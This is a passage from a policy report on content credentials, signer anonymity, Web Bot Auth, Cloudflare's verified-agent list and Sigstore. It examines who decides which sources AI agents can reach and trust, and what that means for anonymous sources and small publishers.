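Masnick reproduces a scenario about a documentary filmmaker whose foreign distributors require software that supports Content Credentials. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. Months later, she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but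 the file contains her name.

In another scenario, a much more careful human rights group leaves its name off footage from a conflict zone but signs its work openly in safer countries. Both sets of files carry the signature of the same editing tool. Few people in the region use that tool, so a government that compares the footage with the group's public archive can work out who filmed it, even though no single file identifies the group.

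In one of the other scenarios, a government uses a law against disinformation to trace a reporter. In another, a local newsroom hides behind a foreign partner until the credentials expose its part in the investigation. Marks & Clerk, a firm that advises companies on the EU's AI rules and attended the launch, mentions a scenario in which a person is kept from working as a verifier of online content because a government objects on ideological grounds.

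WITNESS also warns that an online check can record the time and the reader's IP address and rough location, which could expose someone investigating a suspicious picture of a protest.

None of this shows that a credential has already led to anyone's arrest, but the scenarios are plausible because they mostly rely on things the standard permits. WITNESS also has no obvious reason to exaggerate. It joined C2PA at the start, co-chairs the task force on threats and harms, led the work on C2PA's harm assessment, and supports provenance technology in general. It has been developing ProofMode, a set of tools for signing and checking photos and videos, with two partners since 2013.

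WITNESS has proposed that credentials record how a file was made, not who made it, and that users keep control of their information. In comments on a draft EU text about marking AI output, WITNESS (2026) asked that any data about users be strictly necessary and not be exposed broadly or collected centrally.

Much of C2PA's privacy guidance isn't binding, so WITNESS also wants a way to act against products that ignore it. In *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025) propose a body that could act even against a product that meets every technical requirement, for example by recommending that an authority revoke the product's certificate. Its members would come from many parts of the world and be independent of C2PA, certificate authorities and the companies that make products. It would need a public charter. It would also need an appeals process,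 because it too would have a say in which signatures count and could shut out honest users of a product it condemned.

### Whether a name stays optional

C2PA is right that its standard doesn't require a name, but the filmmaker in the WITNESS scenario never decided to give hers. Her distributors required software that its maker had set to attach her name, although neither of them required her to identify herself.

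A government could go further without changing the technology. The WITNESS report describes a hypothetical law under which journalists must register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. Software would handle these credentials the same way as voluntary ones. WITNESS thinks the more likely near-term danger is a well-meaning regulator who requires credentials without realising how much personal information they can carry.

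An AI developer could have a similar effect, depending on what its system required. If the system accepted any photograph from an approved camera, photographers with one could stay anonymous to most readers. If it accepted only photographs from recognised publishers, a photographer would need one of them to publish the picture. If it required a verified individual, the photographer would have to give somebody their name. None of these rules would require a change to C2PA's core standard.

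C2PA's harm assessment describes a "de facto" obligation to take part if credentials become necessary for selling creative work or ranking well on social media. Someone who refused could still publish, but few readers would see the work if most relied on AI assistants that ignored unsigned material. Giving a name is therefore optional only as long as the organisations that distribute and filter information accept work without one.

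### Signing without giving a name

Better cryptography could let some people meet a demand for signatures without revealing who they are. Christian Paquin of Microsoft compares four methods in his March 2026 blog post *Privacy for C2PA signers*.

An authority can always recognise a certificate it issued, even if the certificate contains no name. If a photographer uses one certificate for many pictures, anyone can also see that the same person signed them all.

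The simplest solution is a pseudonym. An artist who wants people to recognise her work without knowing who she is can make her own certificate and use it to sign every picture. No authority checks her identity, so none can reveal it. She can publish the certificate on her website to help people find the right one, as Paquin suggests in a separate proposal, but her web hosting company may then know who she is. The larger problem is that a certificate she made herself doesn't lead to anyone on C2PA's official trust list.

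One-use certificates stop readers from linking a photographer's pictures through their signatures, as they could with a pseudonym. The photographer's device gets a new certificate for each picture. Google does this on the Pixel 10. But the method alone doesn't stop the issuer from recognising each certificate, so photographers also have to rely on the issuer's other precautions.

The two strongest methods let someone prove membership of a group without revealing which member they are. Paquin gives the example of a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants readers to know only that he or she works for a certain news agency. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, because a court or government could then force it to. With a type of signature called BBS, this would work roughly as follows:

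1. The agency signs a digital credential for each of its 40 photographers. It contains the photographer's name and a statement that he or she belongs to the agency.
2. When one of them publishes a picture, software on the photographer's device uses the credential to compute a proof. The proof reveals only the membership and applies only to that picture.
3. A reader's software checks the proof with the agency's public key. It learns that one of the agency's photographers signed the picture, but not which one.

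The software computes a new proof each time, so even the agency can't tell from two proofs whether the same photographer made them. C2PA's current standard doesn't support BBS signatures, and the Internet Engineering Task Force is still standardising them.

The other strong method uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The photographer signs the picture with an ordinary certificate. Software then replaces the signature with a proof that the picture hasn't changed, that a trusted authority issued the photographer's certificate, and that the certificate was valid when the software made the proof. The published file doesn't contain the certificate's serial number or public key. The proof can also hide which authority issued the certificate, by showing only that the issuer belongs to a trusted group.

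This method has a practical advantage because authorities can keep issuing their current certificates. Paquin has built prototypes of both methods, but existing checking software needs changes to read the anonymised files.

The table compares these methods with the more familiar arrangement in which an organisation signs under its own name.

| Method | Who can still identify the signer or link the files | Who can still refuse |
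|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym | Anyone can link files with the same certificate; no authority knows the name | Any checker that accepts only listed authorities |
| Organisation's own certificate | The organisation knows its source; the public sees only the organisation | The organisation, its authority and list operators |
| One-use certificates | The issuer, unless it takes further precautions | The issuer and list operators |
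| BBS signatures | Neither readers nor the issuer, from the signature alone | The group that issues credentials, and any checker that doesn't support the method |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Neither readers nor the issuer, from the proof alone | The original authority, and any checker that doesn't support the method |

A perfect proof can still leave a photographer exposed if the group is small. If only three of the agency's 40 photographers were in the country that week, a government has three suspects. The picture may narrow the list further, for example by showing the view from one hotel window.

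Anonymity also protects dishonest members. If one of the 40 signs an AI-generated picture, the agency can't tell whom to expel. Unless it has another way to exclude that person, it might have to cancel all 40 credentials and start again. An agency with a few trusted staff might accept this risk, but one that gave credentials to thousands of strangers probably couldn't.

Another approach is to keep identifying information out of the records. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) describes a registry that checks that a photograph came from a registered device, then stores only a hash of the picture and an approximate time. No part of the system keeps the photographer's identity. In some versions, though, a server keeps transaction numbers, which someone with access to a second set of records could use to trace the device. The paper also treats a government or company taking over the registry's operator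 as a realistic risk, and the design includes controls to prevent it.

All of these methods are better at keeping a signer's name private than at ensuring that AI agents accept what the signer publishes. An AI developer can decide to reject pseudonyms, or to accept proofs of membership from large news agencies but not from a neighbourhood group. The agent will then ignore the group's members even if their proofs are valid.

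### Newsrooms that sign for their sources

For a source who can't sign safely today, the most practical option is usually to have a newspaper sign instead. A teacher who films brown water coming from a school tap, for example, could send the video to the local paper. A reporter would call her, compare the video with other evidence and agree not to name her. The newspaper would then sign the video with its own certificate, and an agent that accepts that certificate would accept the video.

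The newspaper has to decide how much of any credential from the teacher's phone to keep. If it keeps the whole credential, readers have evidence that the video came from a real phone, but they may also learn when and where she filmed it and which phone model she used. If it removes the credential, the teacher is safer, but readers have only the newspaper's word. C2PA also allows the newspaper to remove just the location, but a school has so few staff that the time of the recording might be enough to identify her. A zero-knowledge proof could eventually confirm the original signature without revealing these details.

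Taddist (2025), in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems*, studied how news publishers use credentials and found that careless handling could reveal the identity, location or equipment of journalists in the field, which could put some of them in physical danger. A confidential source faces the same risk and is less likely to notice the mistake.

The arrangement also makes the teacher depend on the newspaper, much as a small newspaper depends on a hosting company that holds its signing key. The editor may not have time to check the video, or may not want to upset the council, which buys a lot of advertising. The newspaper knows the teacher's name, so a court could order the newspaper to reveal it. If the newspaper loses its certificate because of an unrelated mistake, future videos from all its sources will go unsigned.

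A newspaper puts its reputation behind everything it signs, and checking a stranger's video takes hours, so it will tend to favour people it already knows and stories that interest its readers. In a town without a recognised newspaper, the teacher would have to persuade one elsewhere that the story was worth the trouble.

Newspapers have always turned sources away, often for good reasons. But today the teacher can post the video herself, and an AI agent may find it when a parent asks about the school's water. If the agent accepted only signed material, the editor's refusal would keep the video from that parent too.

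## Who decides what AI agents can reach and believe

Even if the newspaper publishes the teacher's video, a parent's AI agent will reach it only if the newspaper's website lets the agent in and the agent chooses that page over others about the town's water. Signatures already play a small part in whether websites admit agents, but almost none in which pages agents choose.

### How an agent signs its requests

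Websites have long had automated visitors, such as the programs that index pages for search engines. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network is now automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of that traffic. A newspaper may want to admit a parent's agent but keep out a program that copies every article.

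Until recently, a newspaper had two main ways to tell visiting programs apart. It could read the user agent, a line of text in which a program gives its name, but any other program can copy that line. It could also check the visitor's IP address, but several services may share one address, and cloud companies reassign addresses over time.

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, adds a signature. The current draft standard is by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, who work for Cloudflare and Google. Suppose the parent's agent requests the newspaper's page:

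1. The agent's developer has already created a pair of keys and published the public key on its own website, normally at a fixed location.
2. The agent's software signs the request. The signature covers at least the newspaper's web address and the location of the public key, and it has an expiry time.
3. The newspaper's server fetches the public key, or uses a copy that it saved earlier.
4. It checks the signature and the expiry time.
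5. The newspaper applies its own rules, which may be to admit the agent, limit how many pages it can read, charge it or turn it away.

A company that handles the newspaper's traffic, such as Cloudflare, often carries out the last three steps on its behalf.

Anyone who controls a web address can publish an agent's key there without a certificate authority vouching for the agent. But the newspaper fetches the key over an ordinary secure connection, so the method still depends on the web's certificate authorities. The attackers who hijacked three national domains in September 2026 could have used that access to publish keys in the name of any agent based at an address they controlled.

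Meunier and Major explain that a valid signature shows that the sender had a key published at a certain address, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that a signature also doesn't show that an AI model is involved, because a simple script can use an agent's identity to flood a site with junk. They suggest giving visitors a long passage and a question about it that a language model can answer but a simple script can't. In a test with eight models and two scripts, the method was 96.5% accurate.

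Somebody who intercepts a signed request may also be able to reuse it. If the signature covers only the newspaper's web address, it works for every page on the site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare recommends about a minute (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*).

Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. If someone steals one, the developer can remove the matching public key from its website, but a server with a saved copy will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until the copy expires. In the draft's example, that could take a day.

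Meunier and Major warn that an unsigned request could come from a person, an honest program or an attacker, and they leave each site to decide how to treat it.

### How many agents sign

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent AI agents, found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The survey relied on public information as of 31 December 2025. It also favoured well-known products, so it probably missed some smaller services that sign their requests.

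Google has since begun to sign some of its agent's requests. Rijo reports that Google calls this experimental and advises websites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses. Amazon's AgentCore, a platform on which other companies build agents, also signs requests, but so far it uses one key for the whole service. A website can therefore tell that a request came from AgentCore, but not which customer sent it.

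A website that refused all unsigned agents today would therefore turn most of them away. Developers also have a reason not to sign, because a reliable name makes an agent easier to block. The Index describes a dispute over Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user is like a human assistant and need not follow the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors. Developers who take that view will sign only if it gets their agents better access.

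Web Bot Auth is in use but is not yet a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) approved a working group for it in October 2025. After its first meeting, the group reported in its *WebBotAuth Charter* slides that it had no clear view of the scope of its work. It had planned to finish its main technical specifications by April 2026 but adopted its first draft only on 1 September, according to the document history in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

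The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page directs the group to consider the effect on the openness of the web and to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", but it excludes work on the reputation of particular agents. The finished standard will therefore let an agent prove its identity, but someone else will decide which agents to accept.

### Cloudflare's list of approved agents

Cloudflare is the most important company deciding what AI agents can reach and believe. It operates a reverse proxy, a service that receives a website's traffic first and filters out attacks. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026) found that 23.9% of all websites used it on 16 July 2026, and a later count in W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Cloudflare* puts the share at 24.7%. Cloudflare served about 84% of the websites whose reverse proxy W3Techs could identify.

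Cloudflare's share is smaller among popular websites. W3Techs' *Usage of Cloudflare as reverse proxy service broken down by ranking* (2026) puts it at 63% of the top thousand sites with a known reverse proxy. Cloudflare's choices therefore probably matter most to smaller sites, such as the local newspaper.

In August 2025, Cloudflare created a category called signed agents. Lee's *The age of agents* lists three conditions for inclusion: users must direct the agent, the service that runs it must sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, and the agent must follow Cloudflare's policy. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the remote browsers Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare also included its own remote browser, Browser Rendering.

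Cloudflare merged this category into its list of verified bots on 1 July 2026. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* gives the current tests:

- **Honest identification.** The agent proves who it is with a signature, a published list of IP addresses or a check of its entry in the DNS directory.
- **Good behaviour.** It follows websites' published instructions, doesn't make too many requests, and hasn't attacked sites or tried to evade their rules.

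Cloudflare can remove an agent that breaks the policy, for example because its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose or because it hasn't fixed a security fault. It can also change an agent's category if the agent's behaviour doesn't match its application.

Many agents have thousands of users, and some may misbehave. If one user has an agent scrape the newspaper's archive, the newspaper might block the agent and shut out every parent who uses it. Cloudflare is therefore testing ways to tell websites more about the user behind a request. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Hashed User ID, a code that lets a site act against one account without affecting the agent's other users. The site presumably has to recognise a returning account to do this, so parents have less privacy than they would if the site couldn't tell them apart.

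For a long time, developers who applied to join Cloudflare's list heard little about their applications. Laxman acknowledges in *BotBase for Operators* that developers called the process a "black box". Since August 2026, they have been able to see whether Cloudflare has accepted their agent and, if not, why. Annual submissions of new bots have grown about sevenfold since 2023, so software now makes the first checks and passes difficult cases to Cloudflare's staff.

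### Whether one company has become the gatekeeper

Hogg and Hwang (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, objected to Cloudflare's power in *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, before the signed-agents category existed. They were writing about its tool for blocking AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies. They feared that Cloudflare might block a new crawler that competed with one of its partners, and that outsiders would have no way to examine the decision.

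They also wrote that more than 82% of the web uses Cloudflare to detect bots. That figure is far too high, and they seem to have confused Cloudflare's share of the market for such services with its share of websites. But Cloudflare serves a quarter of all websites, so it can still do a lot of damage to an agent by rejecting it.

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* criticises the approval programme, which it describes as requiring a minimum amount of traffic and removing inactive agents from the list. Such a rule would make it hard for a university's agent that collects school water reports once a term to stay on the list. Cloudflare's July 2026 page doesn't mention a minimum, so the rule may no longer apply.

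Cloudflare replies that website owners make the final decision and that anyone can use the technology. Galilee, Papper and Galloni write in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that "Cloudflare is one option, not the whole stack". They warn that a handful of companies could otherwise control how agents find things, identify themselves and pay.

Cloudflare has also made it easier for others to publish lists. Its *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposed a registry format, a plain text file listing the web addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone can write one and post it on a website or email it. A group of libraries, for example, could list agents that archive public records, and the newspaper could accept every agent on that list.

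Cloudflare is right that it doesn't force anyone to accept its choices. A newspaper can admit an agent that Cloudflare has rejected, whereas a website owner has no say when Chrome stops trusting a certificate authority. Yet few owners of small sites will examine a list of agents. A rejected developer could ask site owners individually for access, but not if its agent visits 50,000 sites. Laxman writes that verified status "increasingly determines" whether sites on Cloudflare's network can easily allow a bot.

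The registry format could even spread Cloudflare's influence, because the company publishes its own list of trusted bots in that format, and websites that don't use its services can now copy its decisions. Other registries will reduce its influence only if website owners use them. When Cloudflare proposed the format, its demonstration could combine several lists on an independent web server, but the company was still adding the feature to its own products.

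Another approach would let visitors get access without giving their names. In June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. As Galilee and colleagues explain, a website where someone already has a history, such as a past purchase, could issue them an anonymous token, which their agent could then show to other sites.

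Somebody still has to decide whose tokens to accept. According to a critique on the blog rud.is (2026), the system would shut out legitimate visitors who have no relationship with an issuer, including web archives, security researchers and people who use the Tor browser to hide their identity. The critique also predicts that people would collect and misuse tokens, and that the obvious remedy would be to make visitors prove what device they are using. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) is a draft of another system for admitting wanted traffic and limiting its volume without linking each request to a particular sender.

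### How an agent can ignore a source without rejecting it

Even when the parent's agent can open the newspaper's page, it still has to choose that page. An agent may find hundreds of pages about the town's water and read only a few. If it leaves out the newspaper's page, neither the parent nor the newspaper is notified.

A default list is the simplest way to steer this choice. Suppose an AI developer gives its agent 50 preferred sources on health and lets it search more widely only if they don't answer the question. The parent asks whether the school's water is safe. A government page on the list says that the town's water meets the legal limit for lead, so the agent answers yes without searching further. The page is accurate about the town's water, but the agent's answer is wrong because there is a problem with the pipes inside the school, which the newspaper's video shows and tests of the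 town's supply would miss.

A ranking can have the same effect even if it gives only a small advantage to signed pages. Suppose the agent scores pages by how well they match the question, adds 10% to the score of any signed page, and reads the top five:

| Page | Match with the question | Score with the bonus | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed page A | 0.84 | 0.924 | 1 |
| Signed page B | 0.83 | 0.913 | 2 |
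| Signed page C | 0.82 | 0.902 | 3 |
| Signed page D | 0.80 | 0.880 | 4 |
| Signed page E | 0.79 | 0.869 | 5 |
| Newspaper's unsigned page | 0.86 | 0.860 | 6 |

The newspaper's page is the best match, but the agent never reads it. The developer could still truthfully say that the agent accepts unsigned sources. Patil's trust scores give unsigned documents an eighth of the weight of agency publications, so they would push the page down much further. The bonus would make no difference if only four signed pages matched closely, so it matters most on subjects that large organisations already cover well.

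The way a developer divides knowledge into subjects, long before the parent asks anything, also affects the result. In Bondar's design, each authority certifies sources for particular subjects. If the agent classifies the parent's question as a health question, it will consult sources certified for health. A medical database can provide information about what lead does to children, but not about this school. The newspaper might qualify as a source on local affairs, but the agent would never consult it for a health question.

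These preferences may be similar across many products. The Index found that almost all of its 30 agents relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Companies that build agents can use different search services and add their own lists, so agents with the same model won't always choose the same sources. But if training leads a model to favour a certain kind of source, every agent built on it may inherit that preference.

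The decision to admit an agent also affects what the agent believes. If a newspaper blocks AI agents to protect its subscriptions, the agents will have to rely on sources that let them in. Hogg and Hwang worry that large publishers will sell access to AI companies while small ones, which can't negotiate these deals, disappear from what AI systems read. Some publishers have started competing to be found by agents. Cloudflare offers a service that measures how visible a brand is to AI models, and Galilee and colleagues warn that a business is "effectively offline" if its customers' agents can't see it.

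Counting the websites that AI assistants cite can show how much they now depend on a few sources, but not what signatures would change, because assistants don't generally require web pages to be signed. A site might be cited often because it ranks well in searches, admits more agents or has better information. To measure the effect of a signature, researchers would have to give a model the same passages with and without a mark of authority and compare its answers.

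The result of such an experiment is hard to predict. Models respond unreliably to warnings, the opposite kind of label. Dahal and Xiong found that an instruction to be cautious made a model endorse more false answers. A mark of authority could likewise have too little influence, or so much that the model accepts a signed mistake over better unsigned evidence.

### What a trusted signature could be worth

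If AI developers come to prefer signed sources, a signature will be worth money. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as AI makes almost anything cheap to produce, checking the results becomes the expensive part. A company will check something only if checking costs less than the company is willing to spend, and a reliable record of origin can bring the cost below that limit.

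Suppose a company runs an agent that advises parents, and will spend up to $5 to check each water test. Calling the laboratory costs $12 in staff time, so the company doesn't do it. If the laboratory signs its results, checking where a report came from costs $2, so the company could pay up to $3 more for a signed report and stay within its limit. Catalini and colleagues call this extra value the "provenance premium".

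They expect buyers to pay it partly because careful and careless work can look the same. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer only an average price, which may not cover the cost of careful work. A signal that is expensive to fake lets the careful supplier charge more.

Their paper is a theoretical model and doesn't measure any premium. A signature also replaces only part of the telephone call. It shows that the report came from the laboratory, but an employee who called might have learned that the sample came from the wrong tap.

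The history of web certificates suggests that the premium may not last. VeriSign could charge for certificates while browsers recognised few authorities, but so many sites now get them free that having one no longer sets a site apart. Signers who earn a premium therefore have a reason to keep the requirements strict, as the established authorities had in 2005 when they tried to get rid of cheap certificates.

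Catalini and colleagues predict that a few large companies will end up doing the most reliable checking of AI work. A company that guarantees an AI system's work needs scarce experts, and it needs a lot of money because it has to pay when the work is wrong. They think the rest of the market may have to make do with unguaranteed AI output. If they are right, small publishers might sign their work cheaply and still not earn the premium, because buyers would want a guarantee from a bigger company.

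The market for access to websites could grow in a similar way. Galilee and colleagues suggest that a recipe site could charge agents a fraction of a cent per page, and that a local paper could sell an article when an agent reads it. Rijo points out that a site has to identify a crawler before charging it. A company that identifies agents is therefore well placed to handle their payments too, and Cloudflare offers both services.

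### Companies with several roles

Several large companies help decide whom software trusts and also sell products that depend on those decisions. The C2PA steering committee seats in this table are as of September 2024.

| Company | Influence over who counts as trusted | Services for other organisations | Products with a stake in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Chrome's root store; C2PA committee seat | Website certificates; certificate logs | Pixel Camera, Gemini, Google's web agent |
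| Cloudflare | List of verified bots and agents | Certificate logs; website protection | Browser Rendering, AI Search, payment tools |
| Microsoft | Windows' root store; C2PA committee seat | Cloud computing | Copilot |
| Amazon | C2PA committee seat | Website certificates; cloud computing | AgentCore Browser |
| OpenAI | C2PA committee seat | AI models for other companies' products | ChatGPT agent |

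Google has the widest range of roles. A newspaper could get its website certificate from Google, depend on Chrome to accept it, publish a photograph that a Pixel phone signed, and then rely on Gemini to show the photograph to readers. The two people who wrote the Web Bot Auth draft work at Google and Cloudflare, and both companies are working on PACT.

Some of this overlap is useful. Google noticed a false certificate for its own website in 2015 partly because it ran both the site and a browser. Cloudflare can recognise abusive agents because it sees traffic to millions of sites. Engineers who run large systems are also likely to write standards that work.

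But each company also has a conflict of interest, whether or not it acts on it. Google could treat its own certificate authority more leniently than the competitors it removes from Chrome, or have Gemini prefer photographs from Pixel phones. Cloudflare could approve its own remote browser quickly and delay approving a competitor's.

Evidence of abuse would have to show that one of them had done something like this. Google's removal of Entrust isn't good evidence, because Google gave detailed reasons and Mozilla reached its own decision. Google explained its removal of Chunghwa Telecom poorly, which leaves more room for doubt but doesn't show that Google wanted to help its own authority. The case would be stronger if Google's authority had broken the same rules and received a lighter penalty.

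Cloudflare's treatment of Browser Rendering is also ambiguous. In August 2025, Lee wrote that customers direct the product, so it didn't qualify as a verified bot. Cloudflare put it in the new signed-agents category that day, and all signed agents became verified the following July. Both changes helped Browser Rendering, but they also helped its competitors Browserbase and Anchor Browser. In 2025, Cloudflare gave Browser Rendering's traffic a bot score of 1, which marks it as automated for customers.

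Galilee and colleagues say that Cloudflare's own products have "no privileged path". To test that claim, an outsider would need to compare how long different developers waited, which of them Cloudflare rejected and why. Developers can now see this information only for their own agents. Certificate authorities, by contrast, have to explain their failures on Mozilla's public bug tracker, where anyone can compare cases.

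## Ways to spread control over trusted signers

Every design for recognising signers relies on some gatekeepers, but some designs give any one company much less power than Google has through Chrome's root program or Cloudflare has through its list of verified bots. Four questions help to compare them: who can join, who can remove a signer, what an attacker could forge after compromising one party, and who could see a wrong decision. Spreading control also has a security drawback, because whatever makes it harder to shut out an honest source usually makes it harder to shut out a dishonest one.

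### Keys that a source publishes itself

The simplest design has no list of trusted signers. A local newspaper, for example, publishes its public key on its own website, as agent developers do under Web Bot Auth, and AI agents use that key to check its articles. Anyone with a web address can take part. But the registry that manages the address can take it away, and so can a court with power over the registry. Someone who hijacks the address can also replace the key, and other people may not notice unless there is a record of past keys.

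Names also change hands. PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, lets developers publish from their GitHub accounts. If a developer deletes an account, someone else may be able to take the freed username and publish under it. PyPI therefore also checks a permanent number that GitHub gives each account, according to its *Internals and Technical Details*. Web addresses have no such number. If the newspaper closes and its address lapses, a scammer can buy the address and sign false reports under a name that readers remember. An agent could treat any change of key as suspicious, but then an honest newspaper that had lost its key would look like an impostor.

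Software can create a decentralised identifier (DID) from a public key, without a web address. Whoever has the matching signing key controls the identifier, and no authority has to approve it. This also makes fake identities very easy to create. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose these identifiers for AI agents and assume that attackers can register valid ones "at negligible cost". In a Sybil attack, one person could invent 1,000 residents who all sign statements that the town's water is safe. An agent that counted signatures would believe them.

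Ramil and colleagues' design ties each agent to a responsible person and has someone put up collateral in advance. If each identity required a $50 deposit, whoever invented the 1,000 residents would have to tie up $50,000, but a parents' group that had tested a school's water would also have to deposit $50. Somebody would also have to hold the deposits and decide when to keep one, which brings back a gatekeeper. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) find that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", and that mainstream AI has yet to adopt decentralised governance.

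### Sigstore's short-lived certificates

Sigstore, a free service for signing software, has a certificate authority but publishes every certificate it issues. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, runs the main service for all developers, much as Let's Encrypt serves websites. Developers don't have to keep a signing key safe for years, because they log in with an account they already have. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, signing a program works roughly as follows:

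1. The developer logs in through a provider such as Google, which issues a signed token that names the account.
2. The developer's software creates a new pair of keys in the computer's memory.
3. It sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's authority. The authority checks the token, issues a certificate naming the account, and publishes the certificate in a log.
4. The software signs the program and sends the signature to a second log, which records the time.
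5. It discards the signing key, and the certificate expires within minutes.

Anyone who downloads the program can check that the certificate names the expected developer and is in the log, and that the developer signed the program while the certificate was valid. Someone who breaks into the developer's computer a week later can't steal the signing key, because it is no longer there.

The damage an attacker can do depends on which party they compromise:

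| Compromised party | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|
| One developer's account | Sign anything that account is trusted to sign |
| A login provider | Sign as any of its users |
| Sigstore's certificate authority | Sign as anyone |
| The log of signatures | Hide valid signatures, or make one from an expired certificate look valid |
| The root keys | Replace any part of the system, with no way for Sigstore's operators to recover |

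Sigstore requires three of five keys to change its root. Its *Security model* says that the five keyholders come from different companies and academic institutions. If each key had a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least three being stolen that year would be about one in 100,000. But if the keyholders lost three keys, nobody could update the root.

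The logs let a developer discover a certificate issued to an impostor, but the developer has to watch for these because Sigstore doesn't. The logs also permanently expose the email address of anyone who logs in by hand, because the certificate contains it, so Sigstore would be a poor choice for a teacher signing a video that could get her fired.

### The companies that provide the logins

Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* lists GitHub, Google and Microsoft as the options for people who log in by hand. Microsoft owns GitHub, so two companies control these logins. If both banned a developer, that person could not log in to Sigstore's public service by hand, even if Sigstore's operators had no objection. Automated systems have a few more options, including GitLab and the large cloud services.

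Sigstore's *New IDP Requirements* sets out how other login providers can join. A new provider has to fill a gap or show significant interest from people other than its own maintainers. Sigstore acknowledges that this "adds a barrier for smaller IDPs" (identity providers), but wants its service to be associated with trusted providers. It may remove a provider that poses a security risk or that developers rarely use, such as once every few months, and the document doesn't mention an appeal process.

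PyPI has similar rules. It first accepted automated publishing from GitHub, and *Expanding Trusted Publisher Support* (2024) announced the addition of GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState in April 2024. It doesn't accept home-made providers. In 2026, PyPI still did not accept Codeberg, a nonprofit alternative to GitHub. A participant in the forum thread *Making Codeberg a Trusted Publisher?* said that PyPI wanted Codeberg to protect its keys better, and that Codeberg had not committed any time to this.

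PyPI's caution is reasonable, because an attacker with a provider's keys could publish as any of its users. Developers can also publish without any of these providers. A participant in *Pre-PEP*, an earlier discussion of PyPI's design, promised that PyPI would never require GitHub or a similar service, but expected that users might ask projects to adopt the features it made possible. Projects that publish through GitHub in the standard way now get signatures automatically. If AI coding agents preferred signed packages, projects on Codeberg would be at a disadvantage even if nobody banned them.

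*Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) proposes a signing service that works with any login provider an organisation chooses. An association of local newspapers could then run one for its members without depending on Google or Microsoft. AI developers would still have to decide whether to trust the association.

### Valid signatures on malicious software

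On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious files in 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. All of them had valid Sigstore signatures. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for building software, describes how the attacker did this without breaking into Sigstore:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and TanStack's automated system ran the proposed code.
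2. That code planted altered files in a store that the system would reuse for its next release.
3. During the release, the planted code copied the login token from the computer's memory.
4. The attacker used the token to get a genuine certificate and publish the malicious files.

The records correctly named TanStack's project and its normal release process, so someone checking the logs for unfamiliar names would have found none. But both release runs failed and still published packages. SLSA suggests that an alert for this could have shortened users' exposure by hours.

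A similar attack followed on 1 June. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that an attacker used one Red Hat employee's GitHub account to compromise at least 32 packages. These too had valid records of their origin.

Requiring several parties to vouch for a signer would help in some of these cases. *DiVerify* (2024), a prototype built on Sigstore, can verify a signer's identity through several checks instead of relying on one provider. One stolen account might then not be enough to impersonate a signer, but honest signers would need several accounts.

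Another defence is to have independent groups rebuild the program from its public source code on their own equipment. If the source code is clean and the build is repeatable, their version will differ from a tampered one. This checks the program as well as the signer. The nearest equivalent for the newspaper's water report would be to have a second laboratory test the same tap, which costs much more than a second signature.

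### Requiring one list, two or three

On the web, a certificate authority needs a place on every major browser's list. An AI agent could instead accept a source that appears on any one of several lists, or require it to appear on at least two.

Suppose a press association, a group of libraries and a consumer organisation each run a list and decide independently which sources to include. Each list includes a given honest small source with probability 0.6 and a given bad source with probability 0.02.

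- **Any one list is enough.** The chance that all three miss the honest source is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so the agent accepts it with probability 93.6%. The same calculation gives 5.9% for the bad source.
- **Two lists are needed.** The chance that exactly two lists recognise the honest source is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. Adding the 21.6% chance that all three do gives 64.8%. For the bad source, the total is 0.12%.
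- **All three are needed.** The honest source gets in with probability 21.6%, and the bad one with probability 0.0008%.

Requiring two lists is better than relying on one because the agent accepts slightly more honest sources (64.8% instead of 60%) and only about a seventeenth as many bad ones. Accepting a source that appears on any one list is best for small sources, but it lets in almost three times as many bad sources as relying on a single list.

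These benefits shrink or vanish if the lists copy each other. The table gives the chance of acceptance for the honest source, followed by the chance for the bad one:

| Rule | Three independent lists | One list copies another | All three are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
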